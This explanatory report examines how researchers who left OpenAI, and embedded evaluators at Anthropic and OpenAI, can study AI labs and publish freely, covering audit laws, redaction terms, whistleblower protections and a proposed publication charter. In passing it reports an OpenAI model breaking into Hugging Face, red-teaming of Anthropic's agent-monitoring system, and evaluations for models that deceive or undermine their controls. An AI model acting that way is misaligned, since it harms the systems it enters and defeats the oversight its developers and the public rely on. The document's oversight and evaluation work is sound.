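Tom Cunningham's later work would be the most informative, because he left OpenAI over limits on publishing economic research. He joined METR, the nonprofit evaluator, where he works on AI capabilities and how to measure them. METR lists his topics as "time horizons", which measure the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a person, and models of how AI might speed up its own development. Its description of his current work does not mention jobs or wages.

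Cunningham could not take OpenAI's usage data with him, and METR hired him to study something else, so his move doesn't show whether OpenAI had been withholding an alarming finding about employment. He can now write about the pace of AI progress for an organisation that doesn't sell AI, which may have been what he wanted.

Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, left in late 2024 and now writes a newsletter called *Clear-Eyed AI*. His most direct criticism of OpenAI came in October 2025, after Sam Altman said the company had dealt with ChatGPT's serious mental-health problems and would allow erotica for adults. In a New York Times article headlined *I Led Product Safety at OpenAI. Don't Trust Its Claims About ‘Erotica’*, Adler argued that the company should prove it had dealt with those problems by regularly publishing data on them.

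No OpenAI employee could comfortably have published that article, which concerned a social effect of the company's main product. Adler did not need secret information to write it. He knew from experience what sort of data OpenAI could collect, but he could not tell readers what the latest figures showed.

Rosie Campbell went to Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems might have experiences or interests that deserve moral consideration. She had already worked on the subject at OpenAI, with the company's support. When she left, she wanted to study what to do about possible AI sentience and how to cooperate with systems that have something like goals, among other questions. Leaving let her continue this work after her team had gone, and there is no sign that she left because OpenAI had banned the subject.

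### Signs of influence

The clearest success for AVERI's ideas is SB 315, an Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law requires leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and pay independent auditors to check that they follow those plans, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The audits start in 2028 and apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California and New York had already passed laws on frontier AI, but neither requires annual audits.

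AVERI endorsed the bill, but so did OpenAI, which called it one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. This makes it hard to credit the law to Brundage. OpenAI's endorsement also weakens the idea that he had to leave to support such a law, at least by 2026. But when he was deciding whether to leave in 2024, OpenAI had just opposed California's SB 1047.

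Interest in audits has spread well beyond Illinois. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to make them mandatory. Brundage commented on a draft of the EU code, which requires signatories to give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, but there is no public evidence that his comments led to that requirement. Governments could have taken the idea from accounting or product safety rather than from AVERI.

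Companies have moved in the same direction. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which welcomed calls from frontier developers to bring outside evaluators into the companies. AVERI is a founding member of the forum. But an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, which is a more obvious reason for companies to want outside help. Brundage's informal comparison of technologies, which he warned readers not to take too seriously, suggested that outside scrutiny usually jumps after a deadly accident or grows very slowly over decades. If that is right, a think tank's main contribution may be to have a workable plan ready when an accident happens.

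The arguments are also closely tied to the careers of the people making them. Fortune's headlines about Brundage call him a former OpenAI policy chief. When he wrote in the Guardian that a company could take longer over safety without losing the race, the headline began "I worked at OpenAI" (AInauten's *I worked at OpenAI. Here’s how tech companies can prepare* summarises the article). Adler's headline did the same. Brundage also uses his experience as evidence, telling Fortune he had learned at OpenAI that companies "kind of write their own rules" about working with outside experts. An academic who had never worked at OpenAI could have made the same proposals, but might have got less attention.

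Brundage has many other ways to reach people in policy. He is a senior fellow at IFP, a Washington think tank, and according to his profile there, *Miles Brundage*, he also advises the RAND Corporation and Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Those connections may matter more than any single paper, and a junior researcher who left OpenAI could not expect to have them.

### Who pays for independence

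AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, which rules out the funding that OpenAI offered Brundage when he resigned. MINT Research reports that AVERI accepts credits for using models from six companies, including OpenAI. OpenAI also offered Brundage early access to models, but his launch announcement does not mention it, so it is unclear what became of that offer.

Credits are a smaller threat to independence than cash, because they don't pay anyone's salary, and AVERI could use another company's credits if OpenAI withdrew its own. They still have some value, but AVERI does not seem to have said how much. Brundage said that AVERI took no payment for the Google pilot.

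AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch towards a goal of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff and two years of work, according to Kahn (2026) in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Its donors include foundations, investors, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. Brundage called the employees "people who know where the bodies are buried". No donor provides most of the money, but AVERI's list doesn't show how much each gave.

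Some of these donors have interests of their own. The AI Underwriting Company insures against AI risks and writes standards for AI companies, so it could gain business if audits became normal, and two of its staff co-wrote the auditing paper. Another donor, Fathom, employs one of AVERI's advisers, who also co-wrote the paper. Employees who donate may own shares in the companies that AVERI wants to audit. Brundage has named these organisations openly. None of them would obviously gain from a particular verdict on OpenAI, but they would all be disappointed if AVERI concluded that audits were a waste of money.

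Critics have mostly objected instead to ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some outside evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to it. In 2024 Brundage wrote that people would use his many connections to the movement to dismiss him, even though he did not consider himself a member and had often criticised it. One of AVERI's donors is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has been the movement's largest funder. By leaving OpenAI, he may have replaced one reason for readers to distrust him with another, though his advisers and co-authors include people with quite different politics.

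Shares in OpenAI are another possible tie. Field (2025), in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*, reported that in November 2025 the company told current and former employees they could donate eligible shares to charity. Her report names none of the four researchers, and it is not publicly clear which of them still own shares. Brundage's resignation post has a passage on how he would stay independent, but he mentioned shares neither there nor when he launched AVERI.

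## Can a researcher have inside access and freedom to publish at once?

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. These embedded assessors have an agreed scope and publication terms. They see much more than other outsiders do, and they work for a different employer. But both schemes are for testing model safety. A researcher who wants to study unemployment or argue for a licensing law has to rely on part-time posts and data-sharing projects, and the companies have said little about what those researchers may publish.

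### The older terms for outside testers

Outside testers used to work mostly from a distance, under contracts that let the developer decide what they could publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of those contracts. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval for anything they wanted to publish. The company treated the output of unreleased models, the testers' own work and the terms of the contract as confidential, although one extract exempted non-commercial research on publicly available models. OpenAI offered to pay all its testers regardless of what they found, and some declined.

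OpenAI said it checked drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive or undermine the people in charge of them, both published reports after this review. But formally, the testers had little more freedom than employees. A reviewer who dislikes a conclusion can also easily call it inaccurate.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a better arrangement, in which four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report itself.

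Evaluators embedded inside AI companies can examine more than those outside. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, trace the practice to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but they could not query the model involved.

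### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. He compared them to the supervisors who sit alongside staff in some banks. On 15 October the company announced it had started with a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

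Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

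METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, suggests how much a company can remove without a veto. The report examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

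Readers therefore got METR's verdict without most of what they needed to check it. As METR acknowledged, much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion. The report still raised concerns about how close companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which also says some people in the field are calling for new regulation.

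METR's earlier work suggests it will publish bad news. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about AI automating research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and it published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. When it reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by the company's models, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with the company's public reasons for them.

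Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some company staff. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR's critical review addresses the concern about social ties, since its staff were evidently willing to displease their friends. It doesn't address the concern about authority, because Anthropic could still end METR's access, whereas a bank can't ask its examiners to leave because it disliked their last report.

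### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access too. Later that month, OpenAI published principles for assessors, including one that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four organizations publish independently within agreed scopes, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The details differ between the agreements.

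Apollo Research has the largest published commitment. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the publishing terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

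METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) so far, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is writing mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the clearest list of conditions for inside access. For six weeks from early December, it will review how OpenAI tests its models for deception and manipulation. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and will decide on any requests for further access. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

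| Term | OpenAI's outside testers, 2025 | METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Transluce at OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | Early models, sometimes with internal results | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | A few models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Scope | Agreed area, testers' own methods | Safety practices, incidents and alignment | Alignment tests; OpenAI decides on extra access |
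| Company's power over the report | Written approval | Redactions, no veto | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Pay | Offered to all | Evaluators should not depend on Anthropic financially | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| If they disagree | Published extracts give no procedure | METR can disclose that redactions affected its findings | OpenAI executives, then a board committee |

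The ban on publishing results from internal-only models is a serious restriction. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so an assessor bound by Transluce's terms who had found the danger beforehand could not have published that finding. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of its foundation's board, will receive Transluce's full findings. The committee could act on a warning, but the public would not know it had received one.

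### Does OpenAI's scheme keep Altman's promise?

Critics say it does not, and the assessors' descriptions support them. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the scheme because OpenAI had chosen credible partners without being forced to, but he thought the company was retreating from Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI said the agreements met its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

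Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow. Von Arx said that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots", and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee.

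OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote on X that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may well be true, but none of this matches an employee's access. The better defence is that these are pilots. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, and its terms will be a fairer test of the promise.

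### Neither scheme is for policy research

Both companies have limited the schemes to technical safety. Under Amodei's pledge, evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether models behave as intended. OpenAI said its first assessments would focus on alignment and safeguards. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, recommend extending embedded assessments to other areas, but their main examples are the security of model weights and compliance with any future agreement to slow down.

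The closest thing to policy research so far is METR's report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Brundage listed assessing AI progress among the six areas he wanted to work on, and legislators could use the findings. But METR reported on one company's internal practices. Nobody has embedded an economist at an AI developer to check whether its published work on jobs reflects what its staff found.

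Like the embedded assessors in these schemes, a policy researcher could still keep an outside employer. The developer controls what the assessors reveal about its internal affairs, but not what they say about the law. Apollo's chief executive has testified to the US Senate about misaligned AI, whereas an OpenAI employee who wanted to do the same would have to consider the company's lobbying position. The outsider's freedom also has limits, because a company can decline to renew access for someone whose testimony it disliked.

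For policy work, it also matters which parts of a report a company can redact. An evaluator can usefully tell the public that a model failed a test without describing the test. But if an economist predicted that unemployment would rise and could not show the data or assumptions, most people would doubt the prediction, probably with good reason.

### Economists and usage data

OpenAI's Economist in Residence programme comes closer to what a social-impact researcher would want. If the academics who work there part-time keep a university post, they risk less by annoying the company than a full-time employee does. But OpenAI does not seem to have published the terms on which they, or the outside economists in its Economic Research Exchange, can release their findings.

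Anthropic has tried a different approach with its usage data. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies. Anthropic collected the data with a tool that protects users' privacy, and the groups analysed the aggregate results independently. The company acknowledged that outsiders could otherwise rely on analyses that often answer a company's own questions, or use public datasets that lean towards casual use.

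The researchers in the pilot chose the questions, while Meta's researchers had theirs removed by lawyers. The pilot researchers still depended on Anthropic to run each query properly and to accept the next proposal. Three studies are too few to show how Anthropic would treat a group whose results damaged the company.

Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election is an older precedent. The academics took no pay from Meta and registered their analyses in advance, and Meta had agreed that it could not block the results. Michael Wagner, a professor the project appointed as an independent observer, praised the research in Science in 2023 but called the arrangement "independence by permission", because Meta's staff knew what data existed and the academics could ask only about data they knew of. He did not think it should be a model for later work. An economist who spends two days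 a week at OpenAI might have the same difficulty, though working on site should help.

### The three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni in October 2026. They publicly denied mishandling sensitive information and warned that the dismissals would have a chilling effect. OpenAI rejected the accusation of retaliation. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing exactly what the researchers shared and what the company's rules allowed.

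The dispute is about the disclosure of confidential information. Nobody has said that OpenAI dismissed them for publishing a policy paper, or for wanting to. An employer can reasonably forbid staff to share details of its infrastructure while letting them publish freely about licensing, so the case is weak evidence of how OpenAI reviews policy research.

It could still affect policy researchers, because they routinely send drafts to outsiders. If a draft contains an internal figure, the author may have disclosed confidential information before any reviewer sees it. A cautious employee might stop asking outsiders for comments, which would probably make the paper worse.

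The dismissals could also make OpenAI's assessors less effective. Apollo needs employees to tell it where to look, and employees who have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an outside safety group may be afraid to talk. OpenAI could reduce that fear by telling all staff in writing what they may discuss with the assessors.

### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers who report danger. A developer may not punish them for reporting to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or can investigate the problem. It also may not have contracts or policies that would prevent such a report. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

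The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably leaves out most economists. Covered employees must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A forecast that AI will eliminate two million office jobs does not qualify.

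One provision of SB 53 comes close to addressing withheld research by forbidding developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If managers cut a finding from a published risk report and the omission misled readers, a covered employee could tell the Attorney General but would still have no right to publish the finding.

Federal law could go further. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, would protect contractors as well as employees who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security. They would not have to show that the danger was catastrophic. But the bill would cover only reports made to the government or inside the company, so it would not protect a researcher who gave a rejected paper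 to a newspaper either.

An older California law gives opinions a little protection by forbidding employers to control their employees' political activities. It might help someone who supports a bill in a personal capacity, but it does not require a company to release a paper that its staff wrote at work with its data.

### What a publication charter would contain

The law doesn't give in-house researchers a right to publish, so a company would have to promise one. A credible charter would let the company protect secrets and dangerous details but not choose which conclusions the public sees. No frontier developer seems to have published such a charter for its own policy staff, though some have accepted parts of one for outside assessors.

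| Promise | How it could work | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review time | The author may publish if reviewers do not answer within 30 days | None known |
| Written reasons | Reviewers name the passage and the objection | Anthropic gave a general reason for redacting METR's report |
| Listed grounds for refusal | Misuse, trade secrets, privacy and legal duties only | OpenAI may not redact Apollo's findings simply because they are unfavourable |
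| Public register | The company lists each study when it starts | None known; Transluce will publish its requests for access |
| Outside appeal | Someone the company does not employ decides | Transluce can take disputes to a committee of OpenAI's foundation board |

The time limit would need an exception for findings that attackers could use. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* makes a workable distinction between exploitable security vulnerabilities with a feasible technical fix, which Transluce discloses to developers in advance, and most problems with a model's behaviour, including effects on users' wellbeing. A company could ask for three more months to fix a security vulnerability, but it would have a much weaker case for delaying a study of lonely users, because nobody can exploit the result.

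Written reasons would have helped Gebru. They would also discourage reviewers from objecting to tone, since few would want to sign a request to change "concerns" to "considerations". Legal reasons are harder to write down because a lawyer's candid note about a study could end up in court. The charter could let lawyers cite a listed ground and keep their full advice confidential.

A register would be awkward for a company that starts dozens of small analyses a month, so the register might cover only studies expected to take more than a few weeks. The company could describe a sensitive project in general terms, but it would eventually have to say whether the project ended in a paper, a refusal to publish or no useful result.

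A right to appeal a refusal is the promise companies are least likely to make. A board committee would be better placed to hear an appeal than the manager who refused the paper, but its members still have duties to the organisation. METR's review of the sabotage report suggests an alternative. An outside reader could see each refused paper in confidence, judge whether the listed grounds applied, and publish a short annual account of how many refusals were justified. The reader could also compare the refused papers with the favourable ones the company approved.

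A manager could still decline a topic at the start. The charter could therefore let researchers pursue a declined topic in their own time, using public sources and noting that they speak only for themselves. Joe Carlsmith's terms at Anthropic already allow something similar.
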